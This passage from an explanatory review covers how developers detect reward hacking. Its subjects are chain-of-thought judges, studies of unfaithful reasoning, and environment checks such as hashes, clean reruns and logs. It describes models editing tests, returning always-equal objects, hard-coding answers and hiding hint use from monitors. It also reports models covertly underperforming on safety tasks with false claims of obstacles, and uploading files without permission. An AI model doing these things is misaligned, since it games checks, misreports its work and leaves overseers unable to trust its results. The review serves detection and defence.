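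A judge may also miss violations because the reasoning trace is long. The trace can be many times longer than the commands around it, and the judge may overlook one unauthorised request among pages of debugging. Researchers could separate this effect from persuasion by padding the action record with irrelevant text of the same length. If the judge then missed half the violations, the content of the reasoning would not be the cause. They could also remove only the passages in which the model justifies itself.

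In the institute's simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra was the judge and the traces came from GPT-6 Astra, so the result doesn't fit the explanation that GPT-6.2 Astra has learned to hide its thoughts. OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, but that finding is about GPT-6.2 Astra as the model being monitored.

The institute's result and the experiments with the Anthropic judges differ in almost every way, including the judge, the model under observation, the kind of violation, and whether the false-positive rate is known to have been held constant. They don't contradict each other or the earlier findings that traces help. Together they show that a judge doesn't always do better with more evidence. A person can ignore an unhelpful page of a record, but a language model produces one verdict from everything in its input,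 so an extra page can change that verdict in either direction.

A developer can guard against this by keeping the action-only verdict and adding a separate verdict from the full view. If either verdict is enough to flag an episode, the combination catches everything that the action-only judge catches. In the constructed table of 200 hacks, it would flag 180, compared with 170 for the full view alone. In the institute's simulation, it would have missed no more than 19% of the violations. However, two judges that each wrongly flag 2% of acceptable episodes will together flag between 2% and 4%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The fair comparison is therefore with a single judge whose cut-off allows the same total rate of false alarms.

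## Testing whether the reasoning shows what drove the behaviour

Whether a second verdict from the full view is worthwhile depends on what the traces contain. A trace can be inadequate for a judge in three ways, all of which could occur at step 4 of the split invoice episode. The model might write "Still failing, run the project's scripts and test again", which omits the reason for choosing that script. It might write "The expected values are out of date, so refresh them", which is a false justification if the model has just worked out that the function loses a cent. Or it might write only "refresh and rerun", which contains hardly any reasoning.

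These failures affect a judge differently. If the trace leaves out what drove the behaviour, the judge has only the commands to go on. A false justification can mislead the judge, as may have happened in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. A nearly empty trace is the easiest to notice, since a program can count the words.

A false justification is hard to prove because nobody can look up the true reason, but contradictions can help reveal one. If a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed, at least one of its two arguments must be wrong, even if each looks sensible alone. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, without planting hints in the prompts, and found that models trained to reason were generally more faithful but still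 not entirely faithful.

An unfaithful trace can still be useful to a judge. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives a made-up example in which a hidden hint reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, later wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The dream is false, but a judge can tell that the answer came from somewhere other than the problem because the trace includes arithmetic unrelated to it.

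METR tested whether a judge could detect that a model had used a hint to solve a mathematics problem. It chose problems that the models had failed in all of ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. The judge, OpenAI's o3, saw the problem, the trace and the output but not the hint. It caught 99.3% of the episodes that used a hint, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. Recall stayed at about 99% when the hints were so simple that the models could read off the answer without reasoning, even though the models often failed to mention these hints. A judge would probably do worse in training. The honest episodes in this test came from easier problems and different prompts, and the researchers had pushed the models hard to use the hints, so the judge could rely on differences that might not exist in a real training run.

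### Hints that changed the answer and went unmentioned

The best-known measurements of omission come from Anthropic. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) inserted hints into multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which reused the design, lists six kinds of hint: sycophancy, consistency, visual pattern, metadata, grader hacking and unethical information. METR reproduces versions that Anthropic used in a closely related test. In one, a Stanford professor indicates that the answer is A. Another contains metadata with a field for the answer. A third shows what appears to be the grading code, a short function that returns true if the answer is "A". This resembles the situation of a model that finds a loophole in its tests.

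To establish that a model used a hint, the researchers ask the question with and without the hint and keep the cases where the hint changes the answer to the hinted option. They then check whether the trace mentions the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

Chen and colleagues also ran a variant that rewarded wrong answers, so following a misleading hint earned reward. According to Young, reinforcement learning made the models use hints more, but the models mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. This result is more relevant to a training-time judge than the 25% and 39% figures, because here the model learned to use the shortcut from the reward itself.

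A changed answer is imperfect evidence that the hint caused the change. Anthropic's earlier test, in the safety document for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, counted a hint as used if the model answered a question wrongly without the hint and correctly with it. When METR ran the same model twice on 198 GPQA questions with no hint, it got 52 wrong on the first run and 16 of those right on the second. Suppose a model fails 100 questions, then gets 70 of them right with a hint and mentions the hint in 15. The mention rate appears to be 21%. If the model would have got 31 of the 70 right anyway, in line with METR's result, only 39 changes are due to the hint, and the rate could be as high as 38%. Anthropic's later work corrects for a model that guesses evenly among the options, but METR points out that this correction does not cover a model that first rules out one or two options.

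The rates also vary with the model and the classification method. Young gave the six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models and found mention rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The 25% rate came from one model and one procedure, so a developer can't assume it applies to another training run.

In one of Young's comparisons, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. The first figure overstates acknowledgement, because the search can also count traces in which the model mentions the hint and then ignores it. Even so, a judge with the output-only view would have missed most of these acknowledgements.

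### A hint can shape the text without appearing in it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out the hint doesn't by itself make a trace unfaithful. A trace compresses a very large computation into a few hundred words, so it has to leave most of it out. They see many of these traces as incomplete accounts of the real reasoning rather than false ones.

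They support this with a test that separates two routes from hint to answer. The hint can act directly, in which case the trace is decoration. It can also change what the model writes, and the changed text can then lead to the hinted answer. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt $x$ and reasoning $c$. Write $x_h$ for the prompt with the hint added and $c_h$ for the reasoning the model wrote after reading it. Then

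$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

In the experiment on the second line, the researchers remove the hint from the prompt and paste in the reasoning the model wrote when the hint was present. If the probability of the hinted answer is 10% with the reasoning written without the hint and 40% with the pasted reasoning, the reasoning text accounts for 30 percentage points of the hint's effect, whether or not it contains the word "professor".

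With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect significantly above zero for all three small models they tested, on all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not name the hint. The direct route generally dominated when the hint was metadata containing the answer. The indirect route dominated for a subtler hint that marked the suggested option with black squares. The pattern was less regular in two larger models. The language model that checked traces for mentions of the hint had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%, so Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other faithfulness tests on traces without even the hint's vocabulary, and the conclusions held.

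Their argument refutes the claim that a trace must be fake if it doesn't mention the hint, but it is much less help to a judge. If a hint steers the model through a series of reasonable-looking steps towards option A, the trace really did produce the answer, but the judge still sees only an ordinary argument for A. Compression is also hard to blame for the omission, because Chen and colleagues found that traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the models had room to include it.

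Repeated sampling is a partial remedy. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question. Among the responses that switched to the hinted answer, they estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces would name the hint. For Google's gemma-3-4b-it with the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% at $k = 16$. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and the extra samples barely helped with the metadata and black-square hints.

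This matters during training because algorithms such as GRPO already sample each problem many times. If all 16 attempts in a group exploit the same loophole, the developer can learn of it from a single trace that mentions it, and then repair the environment. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of mentioning the loophole, 28% of such groups would contain at least one mention, and a run has thousands of groups. But if only one trace mentioned it, the judge would still have no evidence from the other 15 traces. If the judge then penalised only the attempt that mentioned the loophole, training would favour exploiting it without saying so.

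### When the reward contradicts the instructions

In all these experiments, the cause is a sentence in the prompt, which the model can read and mention in its trace. Reward hacking in training often has no such cause in the prompt. The model never reads the reward function, and a particular hack may result from updates made hundreds of steps earlier.

Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested this case in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. For each of three tasks, they wrote a true reward for doing what the instructions ask and a flawed reward for doing something else. They trained one copy of a model on each reward, using the same prompts, so any difference between the two copies comes from the reward and not from a cue that a judge could spot in the prompt. They used gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

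The judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. It received the task, the intended goal and the reasoning trace but not the output, so this tests the reasoning-only view. The figures below are averages over the three models trained on the flawed reward. The last column uses the intervention version of the g-mean² score, with the flawed reward as the intervention.

| Task | Instruction | What the flawed reward paid for | Hack rate | Intervention g-mean² |
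|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer in at most a stated number of words | Going over the limit | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Judging | Score a Gemini and a Claude response fairly, where people rated them equal | About 0.9 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Coding | Write a solution that passes all the tests | Passing at least one test and failing at least one | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.87 | 0.13 |

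The copies trained on the true reward met the definition of a hack only 5% of the time, and only in coding. The judge flagged 18% of the hacking episodes. Those misses, rather than false alarms, account for most of the low scores.

The length task shows most clearly what went wrong. The limit was 909 words for gpt-oss-20b and higher for the other two models. After training on the flawed reward, the models could write about three times the limit, while their traces were mainly about how to stay within it. Training did not discourage this mismatch, because the reward depended only on the output and the update reinforced the whole text of a successful attempt. A trace containing a plan for a short answer therefore became more likely, along with the overlong answer that followed it.

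A further experiment suggests that the trace still affected the length of the response. Yan and Hewitt took traces from the length-trained models and gave them to the original, untrained models to continue. The untrained models then broke the limit in 85% to 93% of cases, even though Yan and Hewitt had set the limits at the 90th percentile of each model's usual response length so that untrained models would rarely exceed them. Many of the traces listed so many topics for the answer to cover that a model following the plan would write too much. Zaman and Srivastava describe this situation, in which the written steps contain the cause of the behaviour without identifying it. A judge looking for an intention to break the limit would instead find an intention to stay within it, although a judge that estimated the length of the planned answer might catch some cases. GPT-5.6 Luna caught more of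 these long lists than the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

In the coding task, the reasoning traces of the two gpt-oss models had shrunk to phrases such as "Output code" by the end of some runs but stayed long in others, depending on the seed, so the scores varied widely. When the trace contained a draft of the solution, the judge could find the bug in it. This counts as detection, but a judge that saw the output could have checked the finished code instead.

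These results are weak evidence against using reasoning traces alongside other evidence, because the judge never saw the output. A word counter would catch every hack in the length task, and the tests that Yan and Hewitt used to define the hacks in the coding task would catch every hack there. The judging task is harder because a score of 0.9 for one response could be an honest opinion, and the bias becomes visible only across many pairs that people rated equal. The traces rarely mentioned the companies, and replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the stronger judge did not improve detection on that task. Across all three tasks, the stronger judge improved the average intervention score by only 0.09.

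The flawed reward functions are also unusually blunt. Two of them reward nearly the opposite of the instructions, whereas a real loophole usually rewards honest work as well. To check whether the contradiction caused the problem, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompts of the length task and retrained the models. The average intervention score fell only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19. It rose for gpt-oss-120b, whose traces listed more topics, and fell for the other two models.

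### Teaching a model to describe its reward

Since the models tend to reason about whatever is in their prompts, Yan and Hewitt tried putting a description of the reward there. The difficulty is that a developer who could already describe the flaw would simply fix it. Their method, reward description training, works out the description from the training run:

1. During the first run, sample attempts at 50 held-out prompts every ten steps and store the outputs with their rewards.
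2. Choose the five prompts whose rewards varied most, and ask another language model to propose eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. Put each description in the prompt of the untrained model, and keep the one that raises its reward the most.
4. Start a new run from the untrained model. Show the description in half of the attempts at each prompt, but update the model as if no attempt had contained it.

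The last step teaches the model to write about the reward even when the prompt doesn't describe it. Half the attempts must omit the description because, when every prompt included it, nearly every trace mentioned the reward. High-scoring and low-scoring attempts then mentioned it alike, so the algorithm had no difference to reinforce.

The method's descriptions were often accurate. Its description of one length run was that responses over the 1,351-word limit scored highly, and its description of a judging run was that the reward favoured Gemini's response regardless of quality. After the second run, the coding traces contained sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

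Yan and Hewitt report the improvement on two scores. The intervention score measures how well the judge flags episodes in which the model hacked. The reward-intent score measures how well it flags any episode from a model trained on the flawed reward, even if the attempted hack failed.

| Task | Hack rate, before and after | Intervention g-mean², before and after | Reward-intent g-mean², before and after |
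|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.00, 0.78 | 0.21, 0.47 | 0.32, 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.38 | 0.02, 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.62, 0.60 | 0.16, 0.25 | 0.17, 0.82 |
| Average | 0.87, 0.79 | 0.13, 0.37 | 0.17, 0.59 |

The average gains are 24 points on the intervention score and 42 on the reward-intent score, almost entirely because recall rose from 18% to 85%. Coding tasks explain much of the difference between the scores. A model that tries to write a buggy solution but fails every test doesn't earn the flawed reward, so the episode doesn't count as a hack. The judge correctly identifies the intention but loses points on the intervention score for flagging it.

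Other false alarms were genuine mistakes by the judge. In the judging task, the method also produced descriptions for the models trained on the true reward, since a developer wouldn't know which reward was flawed. One description was an instruction to score as close to a tie as possible "regardless of response quality". This accurately describes a reward built on pairs that people had rated equal, but it sounds like cheating, so the judge flagged correctly trained models. The method's gains were also uneven. On the length task, gpt-oss-120b hacked in only 45% of episodes after the second run, and its intervention score fell from 0.23 to 0.17.

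The method also leaves the developer with a model that still hacks 79% of the time. Its most useful product may be the description of the flaw, which comes from outputs and rewards and needs no reasoning trace. A developer who reads that the reward favours answers that exceed the word limit can correct the reward and skip the second run. Training the model to verbalise the flaw makes more sense when the description is too vague to act on, or when the developer can't change the grader but wants to flag individual episodes. Even then, the traces mention the flaw because the model was trained to mention it. This makes them easier to monitor, but they aren't independent evidence of why the first model behaved as it did.

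### When a model cannot do the task without writing

Yan and Hewitt's three hacks are all easy to commit. For example, a model can write too much or favour Gemini without thinking about it first. One could still argue that reasoning traces become reliable exactly when the misbehaviour is difficult.

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current large language models, writes one token (a word or part of a word) per pass through a fixed stack of layers. Within a pass, information moves only upwards through the stack. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that a result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes it down and reads it again. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack can perform in one pass must therefore use the text as working memory.

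*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) applies this to the hint experiments. It argues that the failures arose because the models didn't need the trace. A model can take in the hint "the answer is A" at once, then write a justification for an answer it has already computed. If the model needs the trace to reach the answer, it can't have computed the answer beforehand, and the paper argues that the trace then becomes monitorable.

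METR tested whether models' reasoning shows how they use hints. It wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. Some gave the answer outright, while others required the model to count the characters in a string and add a number. To measure whether a hint needed reasoning, METR asked the model to decode it immediately. In 21,272 episodes with hints that the models couldn't use without reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the hint. Expert prompters then spent 119 hours looking for instructions that would make the models hide what they were doing. They succeeded with easy hints but not with hard ones.

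METR's criterion counts a trace as a success if it shows the steps for using a hint, even if it never admits to using one. The models were unreliable even on complex hints when judged by the stricter criterion of mentioning the hint. A judge can still use a trace that doesn't mention the hint when the steps plainly don't belong to the task, such as a character count in the middle of a geometry problem, but the steps of a reward hack may not stand out like that. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a trace could contain only the benign-looking reasoning, while the incriminating reasoning stays in the network's internal activity.

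Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested the argument directly in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. One of their tasks was to assign patients to one of ten thyroid conditions from 22 attributes, such as age, sex and laboratory values. They kept only cases in which the model, Qwen3-8B in the main experiment, had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning. In these cases, the model could not already have had the correct answer before it began to write.

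They then sampled 1,000 responses to the original prompt and 1,000 to the same prompt with one attribute deleted. From the two rates of correct diagnosis they calculated $R_{\text{effect}}$, here the minimum share of correct responses that the attribute accounts for. Faithful traces should use the attribute in their reasoning at least that often. The patient's sex accounted for at least 19% of the correct responses and a field called "query on thyroxine" for at least 24%, yet the traces almost never presented either as a reason.

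Bürger and colleagues also tested when the attribute affected the diagnosis. They took reasoning that the model had written without the attribute, cut it off where the model had settled on an answer, added the attribute to the prompt and asked for the diagnosis. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence must have come earlier, while the model was writing its reasoning. The model relied on that reasoning to reach its diagnosis, but a judge reading it would not have known that the attribute had shaped it.

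This refutes the simple claim that necessary reasoning is monitorable reasoning. What may survive is a narrower version, in which the misbehaviour itself needs the reasoning. Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels and illustrate them with hypothetical reward hacks:

| Level | What needs the written reasoning | Reward hack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | An easy task and an easy hack, such as hard-coding the expected results |
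| 1 | The answer, but not necessarily the hack | The model must reason to discover that the task is too hard, then hard-codes the results without further planning |
| 2 | The hack, perhaps only as a bias spread through other reasoning | The possibility of cheating influences the reasoning about the code, but no passage deals with it |
| 3 | A long enough run of steps devoted mainly to the hack | The hack is so complex that the model has to plan it |

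Bürger and colleagues found failures at levels 0, 1 and 2. They think Emmons and colleagues' successful tests were very likely at level 3, and METR's harder hints seem to belong there too, since the model had to work through each one. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to be monitorable at that level if the required sequence of steps is long enough, but they haven't tested this. Their evidence comes from harmless attributes, such as a patient's sex, which is a less conspicuous influence than a plan to rewrite a test. They also used only four models of at most 31 billion parameters, which may omit things that a larger model would write down.

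An agent can state its plan openly without the plan looking like misconduct. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them and examined 681 runs that two judges had both labelled as reward hacking. In 291 runs (42.7%), the agent identified the shortcut in its own text and presented it as a successful strategy. A language model sorted the runs, and the text may not be the private reasoning trace. Still, the result suggests that a judge told to look for guilt or concealment would miss many hacks that agents describe openly. The judge would do better to check whether the task allows the method described.

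Developers can measure how difficult a hack is for the model. The simplest check is to have the model attempt the task with its reasoning switched off. If it still rewrites the tests, it can cheat without the trace, so a clean trace is weak evidence of honest work. The model could probably manage the split invoice hack without reasoning, since it takes one command. Developers can also make cheating harder, which METR suggests doing so that the model has to plan misbehaviour in its trace. If the model can't write to the folder that holds the tests, or to the scripts that update them, any remaining way to tamper with them is likely to take several steps of planning, and the judge has a better chance of reading the plan before the model acts.

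## Checking the environment for what the transcript does not show

A developer who locks the test folder still needs to detect when a model has got around the lock. In the split invoice episode, comparing the files established what had happened, even without the reasoning trace. Such checks examine the machine instead of the model's account of it. The checks a developer needs depend on how a test run is converted into a reward.

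### How a test run becomes a reward

A unit test calls a small piece of code with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. When the episode ends, the grader starts a test runner, a program that finds the test files, loads the model's code and runs each test. The runner prints the results and returns an exit code, which is zero if every test passed. The grader converts this output into a reward. A model can interfere at any of these stages.

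The most direct way to get around a failing test is to edit its expected value or delete it. A model can also leave the test files alone and redefine something the tests rely on, as Qwen3-4B did when it supplied its own `run_tests()`. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a subtler version. Two lines of a test required the same error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that counts as equal to any string, which satisfied both lines.

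A model can produce a false success signal without running the tests. In *hacktrace*, the model's stated goal is to make `test.py` print "ALL PASS", and in one version of the environment it can edit that file. Replacing the file's contents with a single statement that prints "ALL PASS" would meet the goal. If a grader checks only the exit code, a program that exits early with code 0 has the same effect.

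The model can also hard-code answers for test inputs it already knows. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that recognised the settings used in a particular test, counted how many times the test had called it, and returned a different database name on the second call.

If the model types any of these changes into an editing tool, the transcript contains them, although a judge may overlook three lines among several hundred. If an existing script, as in the invoice episode, or a background process makes the change, it may appear only in the files. Answers written for known inputs may be hard to notice even in the files, because a formula that fits every visible test looks like ordinary code until someone runs it on other inputs.

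### The checks in order

The developer first saves a copy of everything the episode can change, such as the project folder, installed packages, settings and any database. Training environments usually run in containers, isolated systems that start from a stored image, so most of this copy already exists and all 16 attempts in a GRPO group can share it. The copy needs little beyond storage space. It doesn't cover anything outside the image, such as a server that several episodes use.

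Next, the developer protects the test files by making them read-only and storing a hash of each one outside the machine. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents in milliseconds, and changing a single character of the file produces a different string.

The results in *hacktrace* suggest that making tests read-only greatly reduces shortcuts. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked on competition programming problems with either editable or read-only tests. When the prompt asked for a passing test but did not invite cheating, the model took a shortcut in 19.5% of episodes with editable tests and 0.9% with read-only ones. Read-only access may not explain the whole gap, because the two environments used different problems and the prompt for the editable one told the model it could change both files.

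How much locking the tests helps also depends on how a model tends to cheat. On the version of ImpossibleBench built from real software projects, Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. On tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each accounting for more than 14% of their cheating, and a lock stops only one of them. A lock also prevents an honest model from adding a useful test or correcting a wrong one.

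After the episode, the developer compares the files with the saved copy, using fingerprints to find which files changed and a line-by-line comparison to see how. For test files, hacktrace compares the structure of the program instead of its characters, which separates reformatting from edits that weaken a test. The comparison takes little compute, but it also picks up the caches, logs and temporary files that ordinary work creates. A developer has to exclude these, and a model could then hide something in an excluded folder. The comparison also misses a file that the model changed, used and restored before the episode ended.

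The developer then starts a new container from the saved state, adds only the files that the task allowed the model to change, and runs the original tests. In the split invoice episode, the original test would fail because `billing.py` still loses a cent, so nobody would have to decide whether the edit to the test was suspicious.

Rerunning a four-minute test suite for 10,000 episodes takes about 667 machine-hours. Only episodes that passed the first time have a test reward to lose, so the others can be skipped. If a third of the episodes passed, rerunning just those takes about 222 machine-hours. Rerunning can also raise false alarms, because a legitimate solution can fail in the clean copy if it needs a helper file or package that the developer didn't carry over.

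A clean copy doesn't remove tricks inside the submitted code. The tests usually load that code into their own process, so GPT-5's object, which compares as equal to anything, would pass there too. The developer can prevent this by running the model's code as a separate program and comparing only the text it prints, because printed text can't redefine a comparison. This suits competition problems, which read input and print an answer, but it is much harder to arrange for a function deep inside a web framework.

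Hidden tests, which the model never sees, can catch answers written for known inputs by running the same function on other values. They take effort to write, and their results don't prove whether the model cheated. A failure may come from an honest bug, and 150 of the read-only episodes in hacktrace contained a shortcut but still passed the 12 hidden cases for their problem. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests from the models, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary version of the benchmark. A developer can leave some tests visible for the model to work with and keep others hidden for grading.

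Hidden criteria can also uncover poor work that involves no tampering. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, found that Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria on coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. OpenAI built this evaluation after its researchers noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In most of those sessions, the reasoning trace contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors had not flagged misalignment.

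The remaining check uses process and network logs, which can also trigger alerts during a live run. A process log lists each program that ran, its start time and the program that launched it. If the log also records file writes, it shows whether a model changed a test and then restored it. A network log lists connections to other machines. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian press account of six incident reports from OpenAI, describes models that uploaded files to public internet services without the user's permission. An upload leaves the local files unchanged, so comparing files would not reveal it.

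The host system has to collect these logs, because a model with administrator rights inside the container could alter a log stored there. OpenAI applies the same principle to monitoring Codex, its coding agent. That monitoring runs in the service that processes the model's requests, which the agent can't reach, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*. The main drawback of logs is their volume, since one test run can start hundreds of processes. They also have gaps. A network log of encrypted traffic may contain the destination and the amount of data but not the contents, and a process log reveals little about what a program does in its own memory.

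The table compares what three of the checks find when the submitted code is wrong.

| What the model did | Comparing test files | Original tests in a clean copy | Hidden tests with new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited or deleted a test | Finds the edit | Fail | Fail if they cover the fault |
| Replaced the test function from within its own code | Finds nothing | Pass if the runner still uses the replacement | Pass if the runner still uses the replacement |
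| Returned an object that equals everything | Finds nothing | Pass | Pass if they use the same comparison |
| Stopped the program early with a success code | Finds nothing | Pass unless the grader counts completed tests | Pass unless the grader counts completed tests |
| Wrote answers for known inputs | Finds nothing | Pass | Fail |

A model that returns an object equal to everything can get past all three. Someone, or some judge, still has to read the code.

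### Tests that contradict the task

To measure how well judges read code, researchers need many episodes that they know involve cheating. Khursheed and colleagues took the tasks for their experiments from ImpossibleBench, which produces such episodes by setting tasks that can't be completed honestly.

Zhong and colleagues took tasks from two existing benchmarks and had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests in one of two ways. A one-off change alters a single expected value. For example, one task is to count the integers in a range that meet certain conditions, and the altered test requires 3 for an input whose correct answer is 2. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one, so no consistent function can pass both. The model is told to prioritize the written description over the tests, so a pass alone shows that it violated the instructions.

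For the tasks from real software projects, the researchers checked that the altered tests rejected both the known correct fix and an empty submission. They dropped the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting changes that failed, which left 349 tasks in each version. The smaller benchmark of programming problems, with 103 tasks in each version, didn't get the same check because it had no standard solutions.

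The 2025 models often cheated on the software projects. GPT-5, for example, passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Zhong and colleagues gave transcripts of passing attempts to two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

| Benchmark | Passing transcripts | Share the judges caught |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible-LiveCodeBench (single programming problems) | 193 | 86–89% |
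| Impossible-SWEbench (real software projects) | 2,371 | 42–50% for Sonnet 4, 57–65% for Opus 4 |

On the software projects, the judges missed between about a third and more than half of the violations that the test results had established. In one case they missed, the task was to stop part of the web framework Django from using two outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority over the new one. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and described the result as backward compatibility. Claude Opus 4, acting as a judge, accepted this explanation because the code did support both names. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

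These judges are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current judges perform. The difference between the two benchmarks is more likely to last, since in Khursheed and colleagues' experiments stronger judges also missed some hacks on Impossible-SWEbench. It is hard to recognise a contradiction in a large project without knowing how the project is supposed to behave.

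Zhong and colleagues also ran the judges on passing attempts at the ordinary benchmarks, where honest solutions exist. They read some of the flagged transcripts and found real cheating in most of them. The flag rate there is therefore only an upper bound on the false-positive rate, because it includes correct verdicts.

A developer could mix a few impossible tasks into a training run, give no reward for passing them, and use the pass rate to track how readily the model cheats. The estimate would apply only to tasks with similar instructions. GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting programming problems fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. On the conflicting software tasks, an option to end the attempt and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. If the impossible tasks offer a way to stop that the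 real tasks lack, the pass rate will understate how readily the model cheats during the rest of training.

A few passes may also involve no cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the few remaining passes seemed to come mostly from models writing code general enough to handle unexpected tests. This error is small, but when cheating is rare it could account for much of the measured cheating rate.

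### Attempted and successful shortcuts

A model can also cheat and fail, for example by deleting one failing test when another still fails. The episode earns no reward for passing, and a developer who reruns only the passing episodes never examines it, even though the model might delete both tests on its next attempt and pass.

*hacktrace* labels attempted and successful shortcuts separately. Qwen3-8B had up to three turns per problem, with test feedback between turns. GPT-5.4 then judged each episode from the problem, the original and final tests, a structural comparison of them, the final code, and the results of the visible and hidden tests. An episode counts as an attempted shortcut if the final files contain test tampering, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of particular inputs or some other way around the evaluation. An attempt counts as successful if the code passes the visible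 tests but fails the hidden ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the judge's labels on 95.9% of about 107,000 earlier episodes. A human reviewer, using a language model to help read the code, agreed on 97.0% of a sample of 305. Because there was only one reviewer and the sample was small, the second figure is more a check on the labels than a measurement of their error rate.

These are the counts for problems that the researchers held back from training their detectors:

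| | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 15,200 | 25,352 |
| Attempted shortcuts | 2,478 | 5,466 |
| Successful shortcuts | 333 | 4,304 |

Only 13% of the attempts succeeded with editable tests, compared with 79% with read-only tests, probably because printing the expected outputs, which the model could see, is easier to get right than rewriting a test file. The prompts encouraged cheating. They included an instruction to get the tests to pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version described recognising the example inputs as acceptable. The counts therefore don't indicate how often a model would cheat without such encouragement.

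The choice of label strongly affected what the detectors learned. The paper measures them by AUC, here the probability that a detector gives a shortcut episode a higher score than an honest one on the same problem. Guessing gives 0.5. With editable tests, detectors trained on attempts scored between 0.95 and 0.998 at recognising attempts. Detectors trained only on successes scored between 0.13 and 0.65, and all but one fell below 0.5, so they tended to rate honest episodes as more suspicious than attempted shortcuts. The successes came from only 20 problems, and three of those supplied 80% of them, so the exact figures are fragile. The general problem is that training on successes alone labels deleted tests as acceptable behaviour whenever the deletion didn't work.

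The HackTrace detector uses activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it writes the code, rather than reading the transcript as a language-model judge does. The best version that uses activations alone scores each token with a small classifier and averages the eight highest scores. The network has already computed the activations, so the detector needs no further language-model run and can update its score before the model has finished writing. When the turn is complete, a combined version adds two other readings of the activations and 22 simple features of the final code and tests. The whole process takes about 8 milliseconds.

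| What the detector uses | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests | AUC, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural comparison of the test files | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.816 |
| That comparison plus input and output values in the final files | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Qwen3-8B prompted as a judge | 0.672 | 0.995 | 0.785 |
| Activations, best single reading | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Activations and final files combined | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

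The file comparison in the first row was almost perfect when the model could edit the tests, but no better than guessing when it couldn't, because there were no edits to find. Its high score is partly circular, since GPT-5.4 was given the same comparison when it assigned the labels. The prompted judge detected hard-coded answers but often missed tampered tests, so the two would complement each other in this environment.

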